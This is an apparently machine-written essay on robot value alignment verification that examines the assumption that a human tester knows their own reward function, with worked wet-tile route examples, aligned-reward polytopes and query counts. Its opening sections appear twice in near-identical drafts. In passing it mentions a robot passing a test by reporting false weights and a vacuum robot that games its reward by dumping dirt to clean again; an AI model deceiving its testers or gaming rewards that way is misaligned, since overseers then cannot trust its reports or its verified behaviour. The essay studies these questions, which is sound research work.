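# The assumption that a human tester knows their own reward function in robot alignment verification

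## What it would mean for a tester to know their reward function

Alignment verification is the problem of using a limited set of questions to check whether an already trained robot acts well by the values of a particular person, the tester. Brown, Schneider and colleagues say they were the first to define the problem, in *Value Alignment Verification* (2021). They compared the check to a driving test, a short exam that a person could give to any robot, however it learned to behave. Their strongest results are for an idealized tester who "knows their reward function". This assumption is important because the tester's reward function determines whether each robot passes or fails.

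### Reward functions, and a robot with two routes

A reward function assigns a number to each situation a robot can be in, and the robot tries to collect the largest total. Researchers often compute this number from features, which are measured aspects of a situation, and weights, which set how much each feature counts. In a linear reward function, the number for a situation s is R(s) = w · φ(s), the sum of the features in φ(s), each multiplied by its weight in w.

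Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes to a door. The short route crosses four floor tiles, one of them wet, and the long route crosses eight dry tiles. We can describe each route with two features, the number of tiles it crosses and the number of those that are wet. Say the tester's weights are −1 for every tile and a further −10 for a wet one. The short route then scores −4 − 10 = −14 and the long route scores −8, so according to this tester's reward function, the robot should take the long route.

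Each route is a trajectory, one complete course of behaviour from start to finish. The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, and it covers more than the two routes; it also settles what the robot does if somebody sets it down right beside the puddle. (Brown and colleagues also discount rewards that arrive later. The example leaves that out, and nothing here depends on it.)

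A robot with weights of −1 per tile and −6 for a wet one scores the short route at −10 and the long one at −8, so it takes the long route. A robot with a wet-tile weight of −2 scores them at −6 and −8 and drives through the water. The routes score equally when the wet-tile weight is −4. Brown and colleagues call a robot exactly aligned when its policy is optimal under the human's reward function. On this choice, the −6 robot is therefore aligned, even though its weights differ from the tester's, and the −2 robot is not. They give a similar example, a grid world with lava, where the tester's function gives 50 for the goal, −1 for an ordinary square and −50 for lava. In one question of the resulting test, the robot must rank a roundabout path above a direct one through the lava.

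### Checking a robot and teaching one

In most alignment research, a person teaches a learning robot by interacting with it until it behaves as the person would like. Verification starts after that, when the robot already has a policy or a reward function and the tester needs a yes-or-no answer about whether it is aligned. Brown and colleagues write that a teacher supplies examples together with their answers, while a tester supplies examples and asks the robot for the answers. The tester doesn't need to recover the robot's exact weights. In the wet-tile case, the tester only needs to find out whether the robot goes around the tile. The same test should work for every robot, so the tester puts their values into it once, at the start.

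That last feature makes a tester's mistakes more serious than a teacher's. A teacher can watch the robot drive through the puddle and correct it, but a tester has fixed the answer key in advance. Suppose our tester's true reward for a wet tile is −10 but, when asked for a number, the tester writes −3. The written function scores the short route −7 and the long route −8, so driving through the water becomes the right answer. The −2 robot passes and the −6 robot fails, when it should be the other way around, and the test has no step at which anybody would notice.

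### Where the assumption comes from

The idea that the human knows the reward function and the robot doesn't goes back to a model of teaching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described alignment as a game between a human and a robot. The game begins with a randomly drawn state of the world and a randomly drawn reward parameter θ, which stays fixed throughout. Only the human observes θ. Both then act in the same world and receive the same reward, computed with θ. Because they share this reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it.

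"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives a small example that shows how much its model assumes the human knows. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items, then the robot makes either ninety of one item or fifty of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Making two staples earns 1.02, while making one of each earns 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a strong preference for staples and make ninety, which are worth 45.9 to this person. If it sees one of each, it will make fifty of each, worth 50. The person should therefore give up the 0.02 and make one of each. In the optimal solution, people do this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. Someone at 0.44 should make two staples and someone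 at 0.45 should make one of each, but I doubt anyone knows their preferences for office supplies that precisely.

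## What it would mean for a tester to know their reward function

Alignment verification means checking, with a limited set of questions, whether an already trained robot acts well by the values of a particular person, the tester. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, were by their own account the first to define this problem. They compared the check to a driving test, a short exam that a person could give to any robot, however it learned to behave. Their strongest results concern an idealized tester who "knows their reward function". This assumption is important because the tester's reward function determines whether each robot passes.

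### Reward functions, and a robot with two routes

A reward function assigns a number to each situation a robot can be in, and the robot tries to get the highest total. Researchers often compute this number from features, which are measured aspects of a situation, and weights, which set how much each feature counts. A linear reward function multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. This is written R(s) = w · φ(s), where s is the situation, φ(s) is the list of its features, and w is the list of weights.

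Suppose a delivery robot moves through a building where one floor tile is wet. The short route to the door crosses four tiles, including the wet one, and the long route crosses eight dry tiles. Two features are enough to describe each route, the number of tiles and the number of wet tiles. Say the tester's weights are −1 for every tile and a further −10 for a wet one. The short route then scores −4 − 10 = −14 and the long route scores −8, so under this tester's weights the robot should take the long route.

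Each route is a trajectory, one complete course of behaviour from start to finish. The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, and it covers more than the two routes; it also settles what the robot does if somebody sets it down right beside the puddle. (Brown and colleagues also discount rewards that arrive later. The example leaves that out, and nothing here depends on it.)

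Suppose a robot's weights are −1 per tile and −6 for a wet one. It scores the short route at −10 and the long one at −8, so it takes the long one. A robot with a wet-tile weight of −2 scores them at −6 and −8 and drives through the water. The routes tie at a wet-tile weight of −4. Brown and colleagues call a robot exactly aligned when its policy is optimal under the human's reward function. On this choice, the −6 robot meets that standard even though its weights differ from the tester's, and the −2 robot does not. Brown and colleagues also give a similar example, a grid world with lava, where the tester's function gives 50 for the goal, −1 for an ordinary square and −50 for lava. One question in the resulting test checks that the robot ranks a roundabout path above a direct one through the lava.

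### Checking a robot and teaching one

Most research on alignment is about teaching, in which a person and a learning robot interact until the robot behaves as the person would like. Verification starts after that, when the robot already has a policy or a reward function and the tester needs a yes or a no. According to Brown and colleagues, a teacher supplies examples with their answers, while a tester supplies examples and asks the robot for the answers. The tester doesn't need to recover the robot's exact weights. In the wet-tile case, it is enough to find out whether the robot goes around the wet tile. The same test should work for every robot, so the tester puts their values into it once, at the start.

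This makes a tester's mistakes harder to catch than a teacher's. Someone teaching a robot can watch it drive through the puddle, realize they dislike that, and correct it, but someone writing a test decides the right answers in advance. Suppose the tester's true reward for a wet tile is −10, but they write down −3. Under the written function, the short route scores −7 and the long route −8, so driving through the water counts as the right answer. The −2 robot passes and the −6 robot fails, which is the reverse of what should happen, and no step in the test would reveal the mistake.

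### Where the assumption comes from

The idea that the human knows the reward function and the robot doesn't comes from a model of teaching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes alignment as a game between a human and a robot. At the start, a state of the world and a reward parameter θ are drawn at random. θ stays fixed for the whole game, and only the human observes it. The two act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Because they share this reward, the best strategy is for the human to teach and the robot to learn.

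Their small worked example shows how much the model assumes the human knows. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items, then the robot makes either ninety of one item or fifty of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Making two staples is worth 1.02, and making one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a strong preference for staples and make ninety, worth 45.9 to this person, whereas one of each leads it to make fifty of each, worth 50. The person should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 to send the more useful signal. In the optimal solution, people do this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 and 0.554). Someone at 0.44 should make two staples and someone at 0.45 should make one of each,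 so a person near that threshold has to know θ to two decimal places to choose correctly, and few people know their preferences that precisely.

Assuming that the human knows their reward function was a sensible idealization for a model of teaching. The main finding, that a person who acts as if alone can be a poor teacher, requires a human with something definite to teach. The assumption also keeps the mathematics manageable, because when θ is the only private information, the two-player game reduces to a single-agent planning problem. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) then used the human's full information to cut the computation by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

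Later work on these games, now usually called assistance games, kept the premise that the human knows the reward function. Earlier studies had around ten possible reward parameters or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about 10^400, and the human in its model still knows the right one and acts on it. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, also take the objective to be "known to the human but, a priori, unknown to the robot".

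Verification research adopted the same assumption. Brown and colleagues describe the 2016 game as one in which only the human knows the shared reward function. They find that it lacks a way to check whether the robot has ended up with the right values, but they do not question the human's knowledge. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, 2022) had robots judge for themselves whether they had seen enough demonstrations, and one measure was again the loss under the human's unobserved reward function.

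Brown and colleagues ask much more of their idealized tester, though, than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask of the human in their teaching game. That human only has to act on θ, while the tester has to produce the reward function itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never assumed that people could state θ. They start by observing that people tend to misstate their objectives, and they repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again.

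### Explicit and implicit values

Brown and colleagues distinguish between explicit and implicit values. Values are explicit when their holder can write them down as a reward function. They are implicit when they show only in the holder's choices or behaviour, for instance in picking the better of two trajectories in a preference query. The distinction also applies to robots. Engineers can read the weights out of some robots, while others are black boxes that only act or choose.

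Brown and colleagues begin with explicit values on both sides, where the tester can compare the two reward functions and, under some further conditions, a short test gives an exact verdict. They then consider an explicit human with an implicit robot. The tester knows their own reward function but can only see which actions the robot takes in selected situations. When values are implicit on both sides, neither the human nor the robot can supply a reward function. Software asks the person preference queries, estimates weights from the answers, and uses them to build an approximate test. Brown and colleagues say this most general case motivates their work, but they leave many of its questions for later. They don't separately discuss a person with implicit values facing a robot with explicit ones, though this could easily happen if an operator who has never assigned a value to a wet tile looks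 at a settings screen that lists one.

Moving from explicit to implicit values only partly relaxes the assumption. Throughout the paper, the human has a "(possibly implicit) reward function that provides the ground truth". A tester with implicit values cannot write the function down, but it still exists and determines whether the test is right or wrong. In their discussion, Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the reward function is a linear combination of features shared by the human and the robot. That assumption is about the function's form and presupposes that the human has a reward function.

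### Four claims inside the assumption

"The tester knows their reward function" runs together at least four claims, and it helps to give them short names.

1. Existence: the tester has one reward function, and it stays the same while the test is in use.
2. Writing: the tester can write that function down correctly.
3. Reading: the tester can look at a robot's reward function and spot a mismatch with their own.
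4. Choice: when the tester picks between two behaviours, the pick reflects their function.

Existence comes first because the other three depend on it. If the tester has no definite penalty in mind for a wet tile, then neither −3 nor −10 can be a right or wrong answer. *SPEAR* (2026), a position paper on AI agents, takes as a premise that people's intentions are rarely complete, stable or fully specifiable in advance, which would count against both existence and writing. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes the stability requirement by letting the human's preferences differ from round to round. But it fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so it doesn't cover a person whose preferences shift in response to what the assistant does. No experiment can directly observe a reward function in a person, so the evidence on existence has to come from arguments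 about what values are and from whether people's judgments are stable and consistent with each other. Simulation can't provide this evidence, since a simulated tester has a reward function only because a programmer gave it one.

An explicit tester must be able to write down their reward function. Proofs show what such a tester could do with the right function, but only experiments that ask people to write reward functions can show how often they get it right. Driving is the standard example of how hard this might be. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng proposed learning from an expert's demonstrations because it may be difficult to write down how a driver makes trade-offs on the road. Their expert can drive well without being able to say how many seconds of delay a wider gap between cars is worth.

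A tester who reads the robot's reward function still has to work out what the robot would do, because a difference in weights doesn't always change behaviour. Where the tester would have put −10, a weight of −6 changes nothing on the two routes, but a weight of −2 matters. A robot with weights of −10 and −100 may look alarming, yet its function is the tester's own multiplied by ten, so it behaves identically. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) warns that people who understand every feature and weight may still be unable to turn them into a plan. It therefore proposes measuring understanding in two ways: one pair of tasks asks people which features the robot uses and how the weights compare, and the other asks them to pick the best of several trajectories and to demonstrate the best behaviour themselves. These tasks test whether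 people understand the robot's function, but not whether they can compare it with their own. A person could score perfectly on all four and still miss a mismatch because they are vague about what they want.

That leaves choice, which every method for testers with implicit values depends on. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), for example, scores a reward function from −1 to 1 by how well its ranking of trajectory pairs agrees with a person's, so the person's picks are the standard. Experiments on how people judge behaviour can test whether their picks should be the standard. Occasional random mistakes need not make the picks unreliable, because they tend to cancel out over many answers, but the mistakes of someone who is still finding out what they want may not.

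*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model of learning by trial to analyse a person who is still learning their reward function. The person faces a row of slot machines whose average payouts they don't know. The reward function is fixed, but the human learns it only by seeing payouts. In each round the human suggests a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and only the human sees the result. If the human already knows the best machine and errs at random, the robot can play whichever machine the human has suggested most often, and its expected total loss stays finite however long the game runs. If the human instead always suggests whatever has paid best so far, the same robot and the human can settle permanently on an inferior machine, because the human never sees enough of the alternative to change their mind and the robot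 interprets the repeated suggestions as a preference.

A tester's choices may reveal information about their reward function even when the choices are poor by that function's standard, provided that whoever builds the test correctly understands how the person chooses. Chan and colleagues also consider a human who repeats a choice after a win and switches at random after a loss. Playing alone, this person keeps losing at a steady rate. But each choice they suggest to a robot reveals whether the last round was a win, and a robot that knows the habit can do as well as the best possible learner that sees the payouts directly.

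A person can therefore meet some of the four claims and fail others. Abbeel and Ng's driver chooses well but may not be able to write the reward function down. The slot-machine player has a reward function but, early on, can neither write it down nor choose by it. Conversely, a tester might readily write −10 for the wet tile, then compare two recordings and prefer the robot that takes the short route because it looks brisk and competent. At least one of these answers misreports the tester's reward function, unless the tester has no single function to report. Asking the tester cannot settle which answer is wrong.

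## Theory: a test built from a reward function the tester can write down

A tester who can write down a reward function can turn it into a test by calculation alone. Brown and colleagues show how to do this and prove that, under certain conditions, no misaligned robot passes. Their proofs take the tester's function, R, as given. They use R to define alignment and in almost every later step, and they need only answers from the robot.

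### What the test guarantees

Suppose a robot starts in situation s and follows its policy π. Write V^π(s) for the total reward it collects from there, counted with the tester's R, and V*(s) for the largest total that any policy could collect from the same place. The policy is ε-aligned if

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every situation s.

The number ε is the loss the tester will tolerate, and setting it to zero gives exact alignment. Both totals use the tester's R, and the robot's own reward function doesn't appear. The condition must hold in every situation, so a delivery robot that does well from its usual starting point but badly from some odd corner of the building is not aligned.

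The verification problem is then to find the smallest set of questions that keeps the probabilities of a false positive (a misaligned robot that passes) and a false negative (an aligned robot that fails) within limits the tester sets. In the strictest version, ε and both limits are zero.

These error rates also depend on R, because "misaligned" means misaligned according to the function the tester supplied. If that function is wrong, the guarantee still holds, but it only limits how often the test disagrees with the written function. A test with both error rates at zero could still be wrong about every robot according to what the tester actually wants.

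### From best actions to a region of weights

A test that asked the robot for its weights and compared them with the tester's would fail many good robots, because, as the previous section showed, different weights can produce the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) lists the changes to a reward function that leave the best behaviour unchanged, including one called potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns a number to each situation and adds the change in that number to the robot's reward at every step. For example, a robot might get 2 points for entering a corridor and lose 2 for leaving it. Without discounting, these added rewards have the same total on every route between the same two places, so they can't change which route is best.

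Brown and colleagues therefore compare behaviour. A robot's reward function counts as aligned if every policy optimal under it is also optimal under the tester's. To check this without listing policies, they assume both reward functions are linear in the same features and build a set of inequalities.

1. Using R, find the best action in each situation. This step uses the tester's reward directly, and everything after it depends on the result.
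2. Take a best action a and a worse action b in the same situation s. Add up the features the robot would collect if it took a and then behaved as well as possible by R. Call the total Φ(s, a). Do the same for b.
3. Require the robot's weights w′ to favour the better action: w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0.
4. Repeat for every such pair, and discard any inequality that follows from the others.

Each inequality divides the space of possible reward weights in two and keeps one side. The region that satisfies every inequality is the aligned reward polytope. When the tester has a single best action in every situation, this region is exact. A robot whose weights lie inside it behaves as the tester wants, while a robot whose weights lie outside it has some other behaviour that scores at least as high as the tester's preferred behaviour under the robot's own reward function.

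In the wet-tile building, for example, the tester's weights are again −1 for a tile and −10 for a wet one. The best action at the start is to set off along the long route, which has features (8, 0), while the short route has (4, 1). The difference is (4, −1), and the tester's weights give it a score of −4 + 10 = 6, which is positive as required. A robot with weights of −p for a tile and −c for a wet one satisfies the inequality only if c is greater than 4p.

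Other squares give other inequalities. Suppose the wet tile is the third on the short route and somebody sets the robot down on the second. Driving on takes two more tiles, one of them wet. Going back takes two tiles to reach the start and then eight more, so it is better only if c is greater than 8p. From the first tile, the same calculation gives 6p. Ruling out robots that step back and forth instead of making progress adds another inequality, that p must be positive.

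For a tester with a wet-tile cost of 10, all four inequalities point the same way, and the ones with 4p and 6p follow from the one with 8p. That leaves only p > 0 and c > 8p. The robot with a wet-tile cost of 6, which chose the right route from the start, fails the second inequality. When placed beside the puddle, it drives through instead of going back, because by its own weights driving through costs 8 and going back costs 10. By the tester's weights, driving through costs 12, which is 2 more than going back.

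### How many questions the robot must answer

Once the tester knows the region, they have to find out whether the robot's weights are inside it. According to Theorem 1 in the paper, exact verification is possible with any of four kinds of question if the robot is rational (it acts optimally by its own reward function) and shares the tester's features.

| What the robot reveals | Number of questions | What happens to the answers |
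|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 1 | Check them against the inequalities |
| The reward it gives to chosen situations | At most the number of independent features | Solve for the weights, then check them |
| The long-run value it gives to situations and actions | At most the number of independent features × (d + 1), where d is the largest number of situations that one action can lead to | Work out rewards from the values, solve for the weights, then check them |
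| Its preference between two trajectories | One for each inequality left in the polytope, if a pair of trajectories can express it | Compare each preference with the tester's |

The wet-tile building has two features, so if the robot can report rewards, the tester needs two questions, one about a dry tile and one about a wet tile. If the robot reports long-run values instead, the tester needs up to four. The value of an action is the reward for the current situation plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so the tester can recover the reward by subtracting that discounted value. Each action here leads to only one tile, so each reward takes two value questions. A preference test also needs two questions, one about whether the robot would rather make progress than dawdle and one about whether it would turn back when set down beside the puddle.

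The robot's answers have to be truthful, of course. A robot that reports false weights could pass by naming any point inside the region.

Preference questions need careful selection because two parties can agree completely about the best behaviour and still disagree about inferior alternatives. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, except in the trivial case of one situation with two actions, there are always two reward functions that have the same optimal policies but rank some other policies differently.

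For example, a robot with a wet-tile penalty of 8.5 does exactly what our tester wants from every tile in the building. But if asked to compare the short route with a rambling dry route of thirteen tiles, it will pick the short one, which it scores at −12.5 against −13. The tester would pick the rambling route, because they score the short one at −14. A test that included this question would fail an aligned robot over a route it would never take. Questions taken from the polytope avoid this problem because each one compares a best action with a worse one.

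This selection also uses the tester's reward, so the reward determines both which questions are worth asking and which answers are right. A tester who writes down the wrong weights may therefore never ask the question that would have exposed a misaligned robot.

### When the robot shows only its actions

Many robots can't report weights or values. The tester may only be able to put such a robot in a situation and watch what it does. Brown and colleagues prove that a sample of actions can't, in general, verify exact alignment. A robot might act correctly in every situation on the test but incorrectly in one the test left out.

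Assuming that the robot is rational doesn't remove the difficulty. A robot whose weights are all zero is indifferent between all actions, so every policy is optimal for it, including one that happens to match the tester's answers but drives into the puddle elsewhere. Asking about every situation would reveal this in a small building, but a test is meant to avoid having to do that. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a related limit for AI agents, where a black-box checker that is right about every computable policy can need exponentially many observations.

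Brown and colleagues instead offer three approximate tests for these robots. The first checks the robot's action in critical states, where the wrong action would be especially bad. The second finds the demonstrations that would best teach the tester's reward function and checks whether the robot acts correctly along them. The third finds situations where the right action reveals as much as possible about the polytope's inequalities. All three use R to choose the situations and mark the answers, so the tester has to know just as much when the robot reveals less.

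The tests seem to work well when R is right. Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, rebuilt the methods from scratch and ran them in gridworlds (small worlds made of square cells). They also tried variations, including extra actions and rewards that were not a linear function of the features. They report high accuracy and low rates of both false positives and false negatives. This is evidence that the results don't depend on one team's code or on linear rewards. It provides no evidence about human testers, because the experiments used the same reward function to define alignment and to mark the answers.

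### The island, where two questions are enough

The lava grid world from the previous section is Brown and colleagues' version of an island task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small environments for studying safety problems. In the original task, the hazard is water. The tester's weights are still 50 for the goal, −1 for an ordinary square and −50 for the hazard.

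The calculation starts with many inequalities, each comparing the best move on a square with a worse one. A ten-by-ten grid, the largest that Leike and colleagues use, has four moves on each square and so gives up to 300 inequalities. Most are redundant, and in the island example two preference questions are enough. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to continuing to visit ordinary squares. The other, already mentioned, compares a roundabout path with a direct one through the hazard.

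These questions depend little on the exact weights. Suppose the direct path to the goal crosses two ordinary squares and one hazard, while the safe path crosses seven ordinary squares. Without discounting, the tester's function scores the direct path at −2 − 50 + 50 = −2 and the safe path at −7 + 50 = 43. The goal adds the same amount to both, so it doesn't affect the comparison. With ordinary squares at −1, the safe path scores higher whenever the hazard's weight is below −5, so a tester who wrote −6, −50 or −1,000 would produce the same question and the same right answer. The robot would still head for the goal even if reaching it were worth 0, because every extra step subtracts 1 and arriving ends the trip.

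So the island tester needs to know only that arriving is better than wandering and that the hazard is worse than any detour the grid requires, which almost anyone could get right. The example is also easy because, as *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes, the reward that the agent sees in the original task is the same as the measure of safe performance. A tester who copies down that reward therefore has the right function by design.

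Other tasks in the same collection don't have this property. Leike and colleagues give each environment a reward function, which the agent sees, and a performance function, which captures what people want from the agent. In one task, the agent can reach the goal sooner by pushing a box into a position it can't be moved back from. The reward is 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step. The performance function subtracts a further 5 if the box ends up against a continuous wall, or 10 if it's in a corner.

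If a tester wrote down only the reward, the shorter path would count as correct because it saves steps. A robot that took the longer path to keep the box movable would fail the exact test, and one that pushed the box into the corner would pass. If the features didn't include the box's position, no choice of weights could fix this.

Leike and colleagues could write both functions because they had designed the tasks. They say that in real cases the desired behaviour defines the performance function only implicitly, and the human designer has no access to it. An explicit tester has to produce that function.

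### Wrong numbers that give the right verdict

The effect of a tester's mistake is easiest to calculate when there is a single choice to check. Take the wet-tile building again, and consider only the choice of route at the start. Each step costs 1, a wet tile costs a further c, and later costs count as much as earlier ones. The short route costs 4 + c and the long route costs 8, so the long route is better only if

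4 + c > 8, or c > 4.

Suppose the tester's true c is 3. The short route then has a total penalty of 7 and the long route 8, so a good robot drives through the puddle. But the tester states that c is 6, which would make the short route's penalty 10, so the test counts going around as the correct answer. A robot with c = 3 fails because it takes the short route, even though it has the tester's true values. A robot with c = 6 goes around and passes, and the tester loses 1 on every trip.

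Now suppose the same tester states 3.9, which is also wrong, by almost a third. The short route then comes to 7.9, which is still better than 8, so the answer on the key is to drive through. The robot with c = 3 correctly passes, and the robot with c = 6 correctly fails.

| Tester states | Right answer by that number | Robot with c = 3 | Robot with c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (true) | Short route | Passes | Fails |
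| 3.9 | Short route | Passes | Fails |
| 6 | Long route | Fails | Passes |

A tester can write an exact test without knowing their weights precisely, as long as the weights they write down are on the correct side of each boundary that separates one best behaviour from another. If there is a single best behaviour, this means the written weights must pass the test that the true weights would have produced. This requirement is much weaker than knowing one's reward function, which makes the assumption more plausible than it first sounds. For example, someone who doesn't know whether a wet tile is worth 1 step or 3 can still write a perfect test for this choice.

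If the test tolerates small losses, the tester has to know their reward function more precisely. With a true c of 3, a robot that goes around the puddle loses 1 per trip, but with the stated 3.9, its calculated loss is 0.1. If the tester sets ε at 0.5, the robot passes even though its real loss is twice the limit. The stated 3.9 was harmless in the exact test because only the order of the two routes mattered. An approximate test also depends on the size of the difference in reward between them.

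None of the proofs can detect a tester who is wrong about their own reward function. They show that if R is the tester's reward function, then a robot that passes is aligned with the tester. Replacing c = 3 with c = 6 throughout leaves every step of the argument valid, and the test correctly identifies robots that suit a person with that cost. The mistake is in the claim that the tester is such a person, which the calculation doesn't check. Asking the robot more questions won't help, since its answers contain information about the robot's weights and none about the tester's. The version of the test for implicit values has the same limitation, because it also assumes that the tester has a reward function.

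### More environments need more exact knowledge

A stated cost that is accurate enough for one building may be too inaccurate for another. Suppose the tester whose true c is 3 states 3.9, which does no harm in the first building, and then uses the same function in a second building. There, the short route has two wet tiles and the dry route is seven steps longer, so the boundary is at c = 3.5. By the true cost, the wet tiles add 6 and the detour adds 7, so the robot should drive through. By the stated cost, the wet tiles add 7.8, so the test requires the detour and fails a good robot.

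In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study the same geometry from the teacher's side. They consider four ways of giving a robot feedback: demonstrating a task, comparing two trajectories, correcting a trajectory, and pressing an emergency stop. If the feedback is free of error, each type reduces to inequalities on the weights, like those that define the polytope. When the teacher could give only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights most, because each one rules out many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most.

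But Larian and colleagues also show that even unlimited feedback in a single environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward, because some differences between reward functions have no effect on behaviour in that environment. They therefore teach in several environments, chosen because each supplies inequalities that the others lack.

These extra inequalities help a teacher who knows the reward function, but they give a tester who may not know it more boundaries to get right. A single environment leaves the reward function ambiguous, which makes the function hard to learn but also allows a tester with approximate weights to write a correct test for that environment.

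Knowing that the weights are nearly right doesn't help much either. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) examine the common practice of scoring a robot's learned weights by how closely their direction matches that of the user's weights, with 1 being a perfect match. They prove that for any score below 1, the loss in reward has no upper limit.

The same problem affects the weights a tester writes down. If the written function ranks the wrong route first, the true loss is at most the sum, over all features, of the error in each weight times the difference in that feature between the routes. In the wet-tile example, with one wet tile and an error of 0.2, the loss is at most 0.2. But suppose the true c is 3.9, the tester writes 4.1, and the choice is between a route of 4,000 tiles, 1,000 of them wet, and a route of 8,000 dry tiles. The short route's true penalty is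 7,900, but the written function gives it 8,100. The dry route's penalty is 8,000 under both, so a robot that passes the test takes the dry route and loses 100 on every trip. Small errors in the weights guarantee small losses only if the routes are of limited size.

In a more realistic example, Wilde and Alonso-Mora considered a vehicle whose user cared equally about short and smooth paths, weighting each at 0.5. They compared two estimates of these weights, one with 0.4 and 0.6 and the other with 0.6 and 0.4. Both had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true weights. On one planning problem, the first estimate lost 0.08 in reward and the second lost 0.52. When they moved the goal, the first lost 0.17 and the second lost nothing, so the reward lost to the same numerical error depended on the planning problem.

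Wilde and Alonso-Mora then ran simulations of a navigating vehicle, a car on a road and a robot arm serving drinks, using randomly generated weights. The average correlation between the direction score and the share of the possible reward that the robot collected was only between 0.41 and 0.45. In some navigation problems, the robot collected less than a quarter of the possible reward even with a direction score of about 0.95. A tester whose weights are approximately right therefore can't rely on the test being approximately right, though because the weights were random, the simulations don't show how often this would happen with real testers.

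Brown and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that two queries can be enough to verify alignment across an infinite set of environments. The result depends on strong conditions. The tester must be able to build environments with any dynamics they choose and see what the robot would do throughout each one. The robot must keep the same reward function in every environment and act optimally under it, even in one built only to test it.

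Two test environments can show roughly how much a robot values each situation by offering it lotteries. If the tester's rewards are rescaled so that the worst situation is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, standing on a wet tile might be worth 0.40. In one environment, a robot on the wet tile can either stay there for good or enter a lottery that leads to the best situation with a probability of 38% and otherwise to the worst. A robot that shares the tester's values stays. In the other environment the probability is 42%, and the same robot enters the lottery. Together the two choices show that the robot values the wet tile at between 0.38 and 0.42. The same environment can include a lottery for every situation, so one query covers all of them.

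Testing takes fewer experiments than learning because the tester already knows what the answer should be. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an experimenter who can design environments just as freely, but who wants to find out an agent's unknown reward function. The number of experiments needed grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of situations and ε is the permitted error. That is very few, but more than the two the tester needs, because the experimenter has to search for each value. The tester already knows that the value should be 0.40, so they can set the lottery at 38% and 42% straight away.

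The test that needs the fewest queries therefore requires the most knowledge from the tester. On the island, the tester only had to know that the hazard was worse than a detour. Here they have to supply a correct number for every situation, to within the margin of the lotteries. If they write 0.50 for the wet tile but really value it at 0.40, the lotteries will be set at 48% and 52%, and a robot that also values the tile at 0.40 will enter the 48% lottery and fail.

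## Theory: reasons to doubt that a person has one definite reward function

Brown and colleagues' proofs start from the tester's reward function, so they can't show that a tester has one. Alignment researchers rarely argue for that premise. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that the majority never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. (They collected the papers through four widely cited works, mostly on training language models, so the sample may not represent robotics well.)

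There are at least four reasons to doubt that a person has one definite reward function. Their preferences may cover only familiar situations, leave some options unranked, be impossible to recover from behaviour, or change once the robot arrives. Arguments can show that a tester could be in any of these positions and what would then happen to the test, but not how many real testers are in them.

### Preferences that cover only familiar situations

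The human in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' teaching game knows the true reward function, but Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, thinks real people do not know one. On his account, people have many partial models of the world, each containing a clear preference. Such a partial preference compares two situations that differ in only one respect. For example, someone would rather be rich than poor, or would rather avoid an alley where they might be mugged. These preferences work in ordinary life because the things people associate with being rich, such as comfort and respect, usually occur together. When they do not, the person may not already have a preference.

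Armstrong illustrates this with a conversation in which a machine asks someone what they really want, and they answer money. It asks whether they are sure, and they say yes. If people know their reward functions, the machine has learned this person's and can start maximizing money. If people have only partial preferences, the machine should keep asking, for instance about a life of wealth with nothing to buy and no friends.

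A tester who writes −10 for a wet tile is in a similar position. They are probably picturing a puddle in a corridor on an ordinary day, and may never have considered a wet tile between the robot and somebody who has collapsed. Adding a feature for emergencies would only give the tester another weight to fill in. Alignment has to hold in every situation, so the tester's reward function has to cover unusual ones too. The two-query test is the furthest from ordinary life because it needs the tester's values for lotteries between the best and worst situations.

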